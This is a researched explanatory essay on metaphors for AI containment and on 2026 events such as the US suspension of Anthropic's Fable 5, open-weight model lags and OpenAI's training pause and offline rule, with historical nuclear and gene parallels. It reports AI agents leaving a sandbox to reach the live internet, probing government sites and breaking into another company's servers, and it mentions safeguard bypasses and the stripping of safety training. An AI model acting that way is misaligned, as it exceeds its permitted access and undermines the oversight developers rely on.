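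If the company cannot take the model back, releasing it at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = $30 million on average. Testing first is worth 0.9 × 90 = $81 million, because the company never releases an unsafe model. If the company could instead notice the damage and withdraw the model after two months, releasing at once would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = $85 million, slightly more than testing first. "Stop before release" is therefore much better advice for releases that cannot be reversed than for those that can.

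### What has got out

"AI is out of the bottle" can refer to at least five things, including a model's weights (its parameters), which some developers let anyone download.

| What is out | Who can withdraw it | What that costs, or leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that training on huge amounts of text produces capable AI | Nobody | People cannot forget it on request |
| Published methods | Nobody, though researchers can stop publishing new ones | Slower science, including research on safety |
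| Downloadable weights | Nobody, once strangers have copies | Governments can still restrict businesses and chips |
| A hosted service, which customers use over the internet | The company, or a government with power over it, within hours | Customers lose a tool; rival services remain |
| Habits of use | Employers, schools and users, each for themselves | Lost work and convenience, probably over years |

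Companies routinely withdraw hosted models. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* describes how Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, and every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working. Organisations that ran their own copies of open-weight models did not depend on a supplier in this way.

Habits are harder to classify. The Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Customers evidently change models quickly, but these figures are no evidence that anyone is giving up AI altogether, which would be a much bigger change.

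### Two models that disappeared for 19 days

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it now needed an export licence and ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described export controls on AI models and on access to them as unprecedented. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

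In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

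On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Frenkel and Swanson, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*), so it could order the models withdrawn again.

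So a government can withdraw a widely used AI model in an evening. Anthropic complained about the evidence and the procedure but did not dispute that a government can do this. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law.

The withdrawal removed less than it seemed to, though. Users kept any code the models had already written for them. If Anthropic was right about its rivals' models, the ability that worried officials remained available from other companies. The order also worked only because a single American company ran both models on computers it controlled, and the Commerce Department could not enforce such an order against everyone who had downloaded a copy of a model.

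### Weights that nobody can recall

Less than five months after the government ordered Fable 5 withdrawn on 12 June, anyone could download a model that outscored it. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the date when a public closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored 337. Fable 5.1 was the first public closed model to reach that level, so Fable 5 must have scored lower. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached by 9 June.

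Officials were worried about hacking, though, where open-weight models are further behind. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at 64 days when its weights came out and 93 days on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so "three months behind" describes the lag on only one date.

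Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run them. The file for Kimi K3, an earlier version released in July, is about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. These details come from a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it cannot run it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top, and the best that runs on a single chip scored about 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this difficulty.

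Governments therefore have some power over open-weight models through chips and the law. @IT reports that within a week of Kimi K3's release the White House hinted at barring American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by that weekend. A ban would probably keep banks and hospitals from using these models, but it would not stop the person officials have most reason to fear, a criminal with a copy and some rented chips.

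### The case against inevitability

Model weights that are already public cannot be recalled, but the models of 2028 have not been released yet, and people might still be able to decide not to build some of them. The genie metaphor obscures this possibility by treating AI as a single creature. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, discussed the possibility in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published three weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

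Grace argues that technology does not follow an inevitable path. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back, including nuclear power and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterial infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Valuable inventions can go unused even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace suggests that if demand for penicillin was too weak to prevent an eleven-year wait, economic forces drive technology less irresistibly than people think.

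Grace also objects to treating temporary delays as worthless. If a competitor will publish an equally dangerous model three months after the company with the unsafe model would have released its own, holding the first model back prevents three months of damage, or $75 million, instead of the full $600 million. If the competitor is six months behind, the delay prevents $150 million. Either sum may justify holding the model back, and defenders could use the extra time to finish their repairs sooner.

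Her list of examples omits failed attempts at restraint, so it cannot show how often restraint works. Refusing a new technology is also easier than removing one that the economy depends on. Governments could slow genetically modified crops at little immediate cost, but they have struggled to replace fossil fuels. When Grace was writing, few businesses depended on language models. Many do now, which makes existing models hard to give up, but nobody depends yet on models that have not been built.

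Some of the disagreement is about timing. Grace cites Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. The conjecture includes no timescale, so someone can believe it and still think that a law could delay a particular kind of AI by thirty years. People who call AI inevitable rarely give a timescale either.

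The science writer Philip Ball is more interested in who gains from such talk. In October 2026 he wrote in Prospect about the alarm that followed a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic. He argued that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate, helped by a story that makes technical advance "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature". In his view, enthusiasts and doomsayers both advertise the technology's power, while critics of the industry get little attention. He quotes Jack Stilgoe's warning that people who regulate for a future fantasy "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

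Ball identifies a convenient excuse for an executive who would rather not slow down, but he is too quick to group people who warn about AI with people who sell it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, an accusation that makes sense only if they could stop. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Ball also criticises, want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. An industry can also benefit from calling AI inevitable even if that claim is true.

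### Competition, falling costs and verification

The strongest reason to doubt that restraint would work is competition. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes Dario Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in a passage that Grace quotes, guessing that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. On this view, an agreement among today's leading developers would only delay the danger.

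Falling costs add to the number of people who would have to agree. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that the cost of a million tokens (small pieces of text) of about GPT-4's quality fell from $20 to $0.40 in three years, a fiftyfold drop, or about 3.7-fold a year. If the cost of running Kimi K3 fell at the same rate, the need for 64 chips would not keep many people from running it for long. However, part of the drop came from companies undercutting one another, which they cannot do indefinitely.

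It would also be hard to verify that a model had been destroyed. A 1.56-terabyte file fits on a portable drive, and an inspector who watches a company delete one copy cannot confirm that no others exist. Even the June order ran into a simpler verification problem, when Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Training a leading model is easier to detect because it takes a large data centre, so an agreement not to train certain new models would be easier to enforce than one to destroy old ones.

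These replies make restraint harder, but AI's future pace isn't fixed, because how quickly followers catch up depends partly on policy. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models, then three to six months behind, could fall as much as nine months behind. It cited tighter rules on renting out chips and new defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

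### How the belief can make itself true

Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction that somebody will build a dangerous AI can affect whether it happens, because developers base their decisions partly on what they expect others to do.

One of Grace's simple games shows how. Two developers each choose whether to build a powerful AI or hold back. A developer who builds loses 1. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 10. Without a disaster, a developer who built alone takes 10 from the other. If both hold back, each gets 0. A developer who builds alone can expect −1 − 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, and the other can expect −10. If both build, each can expect −1 − 0.5 × 10 = −6.

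Each developer does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the chance that the rival will build is p, holding back is worth −10p and building is worth −6p − (1 − p), or −1 − 5p. Building is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 0.2. A developer that puts this chance at 15% should hold back, and one that puts it at 25% should build, even though both would be better off if neither did. If enough people say that AI is coming whatever anyone does, both developers will build it and the prediction will seem correct.

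Grace says she made the numbers up, and real developers also want money and fame. But Anthropic gives a similar reason for its work, which it describes as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. By December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on Raschka's chart. The bet added a leading competitor to the field. It may still have been wise, since nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

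In Washington, Qian met people who said the United States should get further ahead of China before slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. They kept finding other reasons to worry, such as China's larger electricity supply, although Qian points out that China lacks enough advanced chips to turn that electricity into computing power. Qian calls this more a psychological problem than one of capability, which goes a little too far, because the American lead is short. But if officials named a sufficient lead, such as six months, they would have to explain any further delay in slowing down once the country had it. By asking only for a bigger lead, they can give the same answer every year, and they will usually want American companies to go faster in the meantime.

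## Walled gardens, sandboxes and gates

In the walled garden metaphor, somebody decides who may enter, whereas a genie's bottle is either sealed or open. In business, a "walled garden" is a closed platform whose owner controls the technology, the information on it and the users' data. A columnist in The Irish Times (2023) first heard the phrase in the 1990s, in disdainful remarks about the internet provider AOL. The usual example now is Apple's App Store, where Apple reviews every app and takes a commission on many sales. Apple defends its control as protection against fraud and malicious software.

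Customers get some real protection but have less choice. The wall that keeps out malicious apps also keeps out rival shops, and people who have bought years' worth of apps find it expensive to leave. *On Walled Gardens*, a post on the programmer Michael Tsai's blog, quotes a defender of Apple who says that real walled gardens can be very nice, and that this can be because of their walls. The defender prefers to compare Apple's platform to a theme park, which is safe and fun but expensive, with bad food. The reply in the post is that there are other ways to get these benefits, and that Apple could, for instance, have made it easy to uninstall programs on Macs. A company that justifies its control on safety grounds ought to show that safety requires that much control.

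An older Scientific American essay predicted that the contest between "the freedom of openness and the safety of the walled garden" would outlast the brands of its time. The writer accepted that a free internet might need some locks, but wanted groups with shared norms, rather than a single gatekeeper, to hold the keys.

### English and Persian gardens

*The Walled Garden*, a 2025 essay from GCDI at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, tries to reclaim the phrase for AI research. It contrasts English gardens, which are private and walled to keep people out, with Persian gardens, which are larger, shared spaces where walls protect plants from a harsh climate and people manage the water together. The essay recommends the Persian model, in which a community sets boundaries around its own data.

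This contrast is shaky as garden history. Many of the great Persian gardens belonged to kings and had a strict geometric plan, and many English walls were built to shelter fruit trees from frost. The contrast makes more sense as one between two kinds of owner.

The essay's main good example is Lisbon, where city engineers use a computer model to simulate the effects of storms and floods. The model uses the city's own data, and residents can reportedly trace how it affects decisions about their neighbourhoods. In Pulo Aceh, Indonesia, local fishers helped decide where to put ocean sensors, and the readings circulate through village meetings. The bad example is Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a sensor-filled neighbourhood "from the internet up". Residents objected that nobody had asked for their consent, and the company abandoned the project in 2020.

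By the essay's own account, Sidewalk Labs' plan for Toronto would have put companies in control of public life. That makes it a walled garden in the old commercial sense, although the essay presents it as a warning about having no walls. Lisbon and Toronto differ mainly in who controls access. The essay also offers no evidence that Lisbon's residents use their access, or that being local improves the model's flood forecasts.

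The walls in these examples protect data and the people it describes. Nobody worries that Lisbon's flood model will leave.

### Sandbox, cage, gate and trellis

Programmers borrowed the word "sandbox" from the low-edged area where children play. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that sandboxes are places to run security tests or analyse unsafe code. The word suggests that whatever happens inside is play and that an adult is nearby, which is misleading for models that can get into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July.

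"Box" and "cage" suggest a prison. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls confinement "boxing" and classes it among the ways to limit what an AI can do, rather than shape what it wants. The prison image conveys the danger more clearly than the sandbox does, but it also implies that the AI wants to escape. A model that leaves only to look for an answer may have no such wish.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, uses a gate as a metaphor for choosing which AI to build at all. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asks governments to close the gates to AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. AI with only one or two of these properties could still be built as a tool, though some of it would need careful management. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than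 any human and does nothing else, is among the safest.

Governments would keep the gates closed by measuring the computing power that goes into AI, capping it for both training and use, and making developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm. Aguirre thinks they could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. "Gate" suits his plan better than "wall" because he would let humanity decide to open the gates later, once people know how to do so safely.

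Aguirre's three properties come in degrees, however, which fits poorly with the image of a gate at one point on a road. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he judged that AI tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. The best agents had time horizons of about an hour then, as measured by METR, and have many times that now. They are well past the systems he had in mind, and it is hard to say which side of the gate they are on.

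OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed something like a series of gates. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grows. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a set threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say how anyone would enforce this or what governments would do.

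Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave, describes a constitution of this kind as "less like a cage and more like a trellis", because it provides support and leaves room for growth. The company argues that values imposed from outside are likely to be brittle, whereas values someone has examined and accepted are more robust. Unlike a walled garden, a trellis doesn't enclose what grows there. The image presents control as tending and fits with the idea that AI is grown.

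Parts of the document resemble a cage more than the trellis image suggests. In it, Anthropic sets a few hard constraints that Claude should never break, even if they seem wrong in a particular case, and asks Claude not to undermine the company's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct it. Anthropic acknowledges that this puts Claude somewhat closer to obedience than would ultimately be ideal, and says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. It also acknowledges that its commercial interests might affect which traits it encourages.

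When Anthropic announced the constitution, it wrote that explaining its intentions made training "more likely to cultivate good values", but conceded that Claude might not always live up to them. Giving reasons reduced misbehaviour in tests by Kutasov and colleagues, which is some evidence that this kind of tending works.

| Image | Who is inside | Who is kept out | Who holds the key | Where control comes from |
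|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial walled garden | Customers and approved products | Rivals and malicious software | The company | The wall |
| Shared garden | A community and its data | Anyone who would exploit the data | The community or its city | Tending, behind a wall |
| Sandbox | A program or model under test | Nobody in particular; the wall keeps the program in | The developer | The wall, with someone watching |
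| Box or cage | An AI that may want to leave | Nobody in particular; the wall keeps the AI in | The jailer | The wall |
| Gate | People and AI tools | AGI and superintelligence | Governments | The gate, plus rules for the tools inside |
| Trellis | Nobody | Nobody | There is no lock; the gardener has the shears | Tending |

A closed AI model, which customers can use only through its owner's service, resembles both a walled garden and a cage. Restricting access stops competitors from copying the weights, as a garden wall protects what is inside. It also protects people outside, as a cage does, by letting the company turn away dangerous users or switch the model off. The company can defend the restriction as a safety measure while profiting from the protection against competitors.

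### Closed models and their owners

The case for closed models rests on what a company can do after release. Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in October that open models are inherently riskier. *Ředitel Anthropic varuje před open source AI modely*, a Czech article on volny.centrum.cz, explains the reasoning. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse as it happens, change the filters and block a customer. A developer that has published the weights can't do any of this with other people's copies. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

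People who download a model can also retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Researchers have found this surprisingly easy, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The same summary describes a report in which Anthropic called GLM-5.3, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a major cyberattack risk.

Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its warnings deserve some suspicion. But OpenAI makes much the same point in documentation about its own open-weight models, where it has little reason to exaggerate their dangers.

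The best argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that this is the clearest reason for them. The owner of a closed model decides who may use it, for what and at what price, and a government can put pressure on the owner, as the Commerce Department did in June. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that without open models, governments could more easily interfere with access to information. Open models are also often cheaper. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones.

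Aguirre doubts that open models would spread power very far. He notes that free operating systems have existed for decades, but Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market.

Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, argues that openness also helps security, because people can fix the flaws they can see. That has worked well for open-source software, where a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. The argument is less convincing for open-weight models, because their makers usually keep the training data and code secret, and the weights are billions of numbers with no faulty line to find.

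In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Joshua Saxe accepts that attackers can strip the safety training from open models, which lag only a few months behind closed ones. But he thinks attackers avoid closed models because the companies monitor them. He concludes that keeping the best closed models from the public mainly hurts defenders, who outnumber attackers and have more computing power. In July, Hugging Face had a similar problem with the filters on commercial models.

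The wall's value depends on the alternatives. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt an attack with a closed model, and its filters stop 900 of them. If no other model is good enough, the wall prevents 900 attacks. If those 900 criminals can switch to an open model that works 80% of the time, 720 of the attacks happen anyway and the wall prevents only 180. The wall is most useful where open models are far behind closed ones, and they lag more in cybersecurity than in general ability.

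Saxe also wants American companies to release more open models, because he considers it very risky for them to abandon that market. This is in tension with the rest of his case, because a stronger open model would help defenders but also shorten open models' lag behind closed ones, which gives the monitoring of closed models much of its value.

Closed models are therefore safer in one important respect, but they also protect their owners. The objection to Apple's wall helps to separate these two effects. To stop criminals from misusing a model, a company needs to keep the weights private and monitor its customers, but it doesn't need to shut out independent inspectors or make it hard for customers to move their data to a rival.

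In November OpenAI agreed to give access to four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the plan to commitments it had made to the White House. The agreement doesn't give the organisations independent access, since OpenAI still chooses whom to let inside the wall, but those that publish their findings make it harder for the company to hide what is there.

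### The September pause and the offline rule

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The pause was separate from the two-week halt to some reinforcement learning that OpenAI had described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August.

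The announcement came within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

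During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It admitted that such documents could not yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

Training restarted on 1 October. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without internet access. It will use stored web pages instead, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world". OpenAI will keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not explain what those safeguards would be. Anthropic had also begun restricting internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

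OpenAI had first tried a partial wall after the Hugging Face incident, cutting many connections but keeping some for routine work such as logging. It then had its own agents look for weaknesses, and Business Standard reports that they found some in almost every service that still had a limited connection.

Complete separation would be expensive. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres and doubted that the security benefits would justify the cost to a company acting alone. It also quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who complained that outsiders think a sandbox is simple. The engineer said that training runs need many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers keep changing the test environments. OpenAI's leaders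 say the pause hurt the company competitively, and that they cannot tell whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. They want shared standards so that the more careful companies do not fall behind.

OpenAI holds nearly all the controls over this enclosure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system that can stop any research job's output within 35 seconds of an order and that refuses every request if it breaks down. Researchers must also link each job that uses agents to an approved safety case. Outside the company, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

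OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As models gain broader access, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Gardeners do something similar with seedlings raised under glass. They put them outdoors for a few hours a day before planting them out, because sheltered plants often fail in the wind. A model that will browse the web for customers also has to leave the sandbox eventually, and stored pages cannot prepare it for everything on the live internet.

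The wall was useful in September even though it had a gap. OpenAI had claimed in its safety case that the model could not reach the internet, so a single contact with a chatbot disproved the claim, and it was clear who had to respond. During the pause that followed, the company had time to repair the gap and test the rest of the system. A model with no live connection also has far fewer opportunities to harm anyone, whatever its aims.

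But confinement cannot make a model trustworthy. A good model and a bad one will both have harmless records if they have no opportunity to do harm. Attempts to get out are more informative, if somebody is watching for them. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised what it did.

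## The same images in debates about nuclear weapons, genes and the internet

Most of these images are older than the debate about AI. Politicians called the atomic bomb a genie, biologists and city councillors invoked Frankenstein's monster in arguments about genes, and lawyers treated the internet as a highway and a frontier. Those debates are decades old, so we know what people did while using each image and how it turned out. It is harder to say how much the image itself contributed to the outcome, because there were nearly always other causes.

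### Monsters, earthquakes and a friendly genie

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, some newspaper writers invoked Prometheus stealing fire or Faust's deal with the devil, but most often they called the bomb Frankenstein's monster, according to the historian Andrew Rotter in American Heritage's *Atomic Aftermath*. In that story the scientist is to blame. Other newspapers compared the bomb to disasters their readers knew, an earthquake in Mexico and a volcano in Trinidad. Rotter points out that nobody is responsible for an earthquake, so these comparisons let people avoid blaming anyone. The bomb's makers could find similar comfort in thinking that its secret had always been there for somebody to discover.

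The genie, now an image of something nobody can call back, once helped promote nuclear power as a servant that people could master. Officials in the Eisenhower administration proposed a film about peaceful atomic energy to Walt Disney, as Physics Today's *Science television in the Sputnik age* recounts, and *Our Friend the Atom* reached American television in January 1957. It retold the *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the genie. The presenter also stressed the need for strict controls, according to D23's *Our Friend the Atom (television)*, a page from Disney's fan club. Governments had stronger reasons than the film to build reactors, including the technology they already had from making bombs.

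### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. Senator John F. Kennedy said it was losing "the satellite missile race" and blamed complacency and budget cuts.

American intelligence agencies could follow Soviet test flights, but they had very little evidence of how many missiles were entering service. A CIA history (1975) calls this a major "information gap", which spies, intercepted signals and photographs closed only in late 1961. CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) records that the agencies' joint estimates fell steeply in the meantime. The Air Force's dissent appears in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), and a later estimate, which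 the State Department also published, gives the actual figure.

| Date of estimate | What it covered | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | What the Soviet Union could have by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| February 1960 | What it would probably have in mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | What it had at that time | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | What it had in mid-1961 | About 50 |
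| Later finding | How many launchers it built for its first ICBM | 4 |

The Soviet Union was behind in the missile race that Americans thought it was leading. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during these years.

Part of the error came from an unequal comparison. Thielmann explains that until 1960, officials told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and critics compared that number with how many the United States planned to build. Analysts also reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and they came closer to the truth about ICBMs.

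The agencies did not publish their estimates, but the numbers still became public. In early 1960, CIA head Allen Dulles refused to tell senators what was in the latest estimate. Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12 instead, and the next day's New York Times reported that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. The historian John Prados told this story at an event transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

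Several groups gained from the belief in a missile gap. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and the Democrats wanted an issue for the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Americans to believe in Soviet power, so he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy may have believed what he said about the gap. He received an intelligence briefing before the election, but Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that only a satellite mission in late 1961 definitely proved that Siberia held no hidden missile force.

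The CIA concludes that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and puts more weight on Sputnik and the public comparisons that followed. That seems right, and it leaves a modest role for the race metaphor, which made "who is ahead?" the obvious question before satellites enabled anyone in Washington to answer it.

The United States continued its build-up despite that answer, deploying 1,000 new Minuteman ICBMs. When Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why the country needed so many, the reply was largely political, according to the historian Tim Naftali. Nobody wanted to risk America falling behind four years later if the Soviets began a large new programme. The Soviet Union later built a huge force of its own, perhaps partly in response.

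The strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned against generalizing from the missile gap. He calculated that American officials had underestimated Soviet missile deployments for much longer than the roughly three years when they expected a gap (Wohlstetter, 1974). Anyone who cites the missile gap to dismiss today's claims about China therefore still has to count chips and compare models.

### A race to the Moon

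Sputnik also led to the space race, which fits the metaphor far better. In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. He chose a distant finish line because the United States was behind, and a Moon landing was difficult enough to give American engineers time to catch up. He also badly needed a success after the failed invasion of Cuba that April.

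Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, hundreds of millions of people watched it on television, and nobody could dispute who had won. The American government cancelled three later landings, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972. Losing hurt the Soviet Union's prestige but not its security. In 1975 the two countries docked their spacecraft in orbit. Kennedy had even proposed a joint Moon expedition to the United Nations in September 1963, while the race was still on.

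AI has no clear finish line like the Moon landing, since developers disagree even about what would count as AGI. But the space race shows that a government can choose the finish line. A country competing with China over AI could aim to be the first to cure a particular disease with it, and coming second would not be a disaster.

### Getting the genie back in

Kennedy was not hopeful when a reporter asked him on 8 May 1963 about the chances of a treaty with the Soviet Union to ban nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said that without an agreement that year, perhaps "the genie is out of the bottle" and nobody would ever get it back in. On 8 August he sent the Senate a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, called the treaty an opening wedge in the effort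 to "get the genie back in the bottle".

In May, Kennedy's genie stood for another round of American and Soviet tests, and in August for more countries acquiring the bomb. He used the image first to set a deadline and then to claim some progress, so saying the genie is "out of the bottle" need not mean that nothing can be done.

His message to the Senate relied on more practical arguments. The treaty banned only tests that the United States could detect for itself, and it would reduce the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. It also allowed underground testing, in which America had more experience than any other country. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments.

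The treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. France and China, which had not signed, continued theirs until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did much less to slow the development of weapons, since the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

Later agreements went further, and they show that rivals can slow an arms race or even reverse it for a generation, though they can also start it again. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than 80%. Treaties with inspections helped, but so did the collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed most of the reason for the contest. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more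 slowly while states deploy new ones faster. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, dispute the claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because people still know how to build them. They argue that designers depend on tacit knowledge, skills that they learn from one another and cannot fully write down. If design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, later designers would have to reinvent much of it, and in that qualified sense nuclear weapons would have been uninvented. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly describes lasting disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. Both accounts describe a capability that people have to maintain and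 can let decay, rather than a genie that escapes in a single moment.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar rules

Researchers who study public debate about science have a category for images of escaped genies and monsters that turn on their makers. In *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, Nisbet and Scheufele group Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster and "runaway science" in one frame. Their other frames include social progress, economic competitiveness, ethics, scientific uncertainty and public accountability. They note that people use the runaway frame both to call for precaution and to express fatalism, the feeling that there is no turning back.

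In the dispute over recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, people mostly used the image to call for precaution. Before those calls, in July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke this moratorium.

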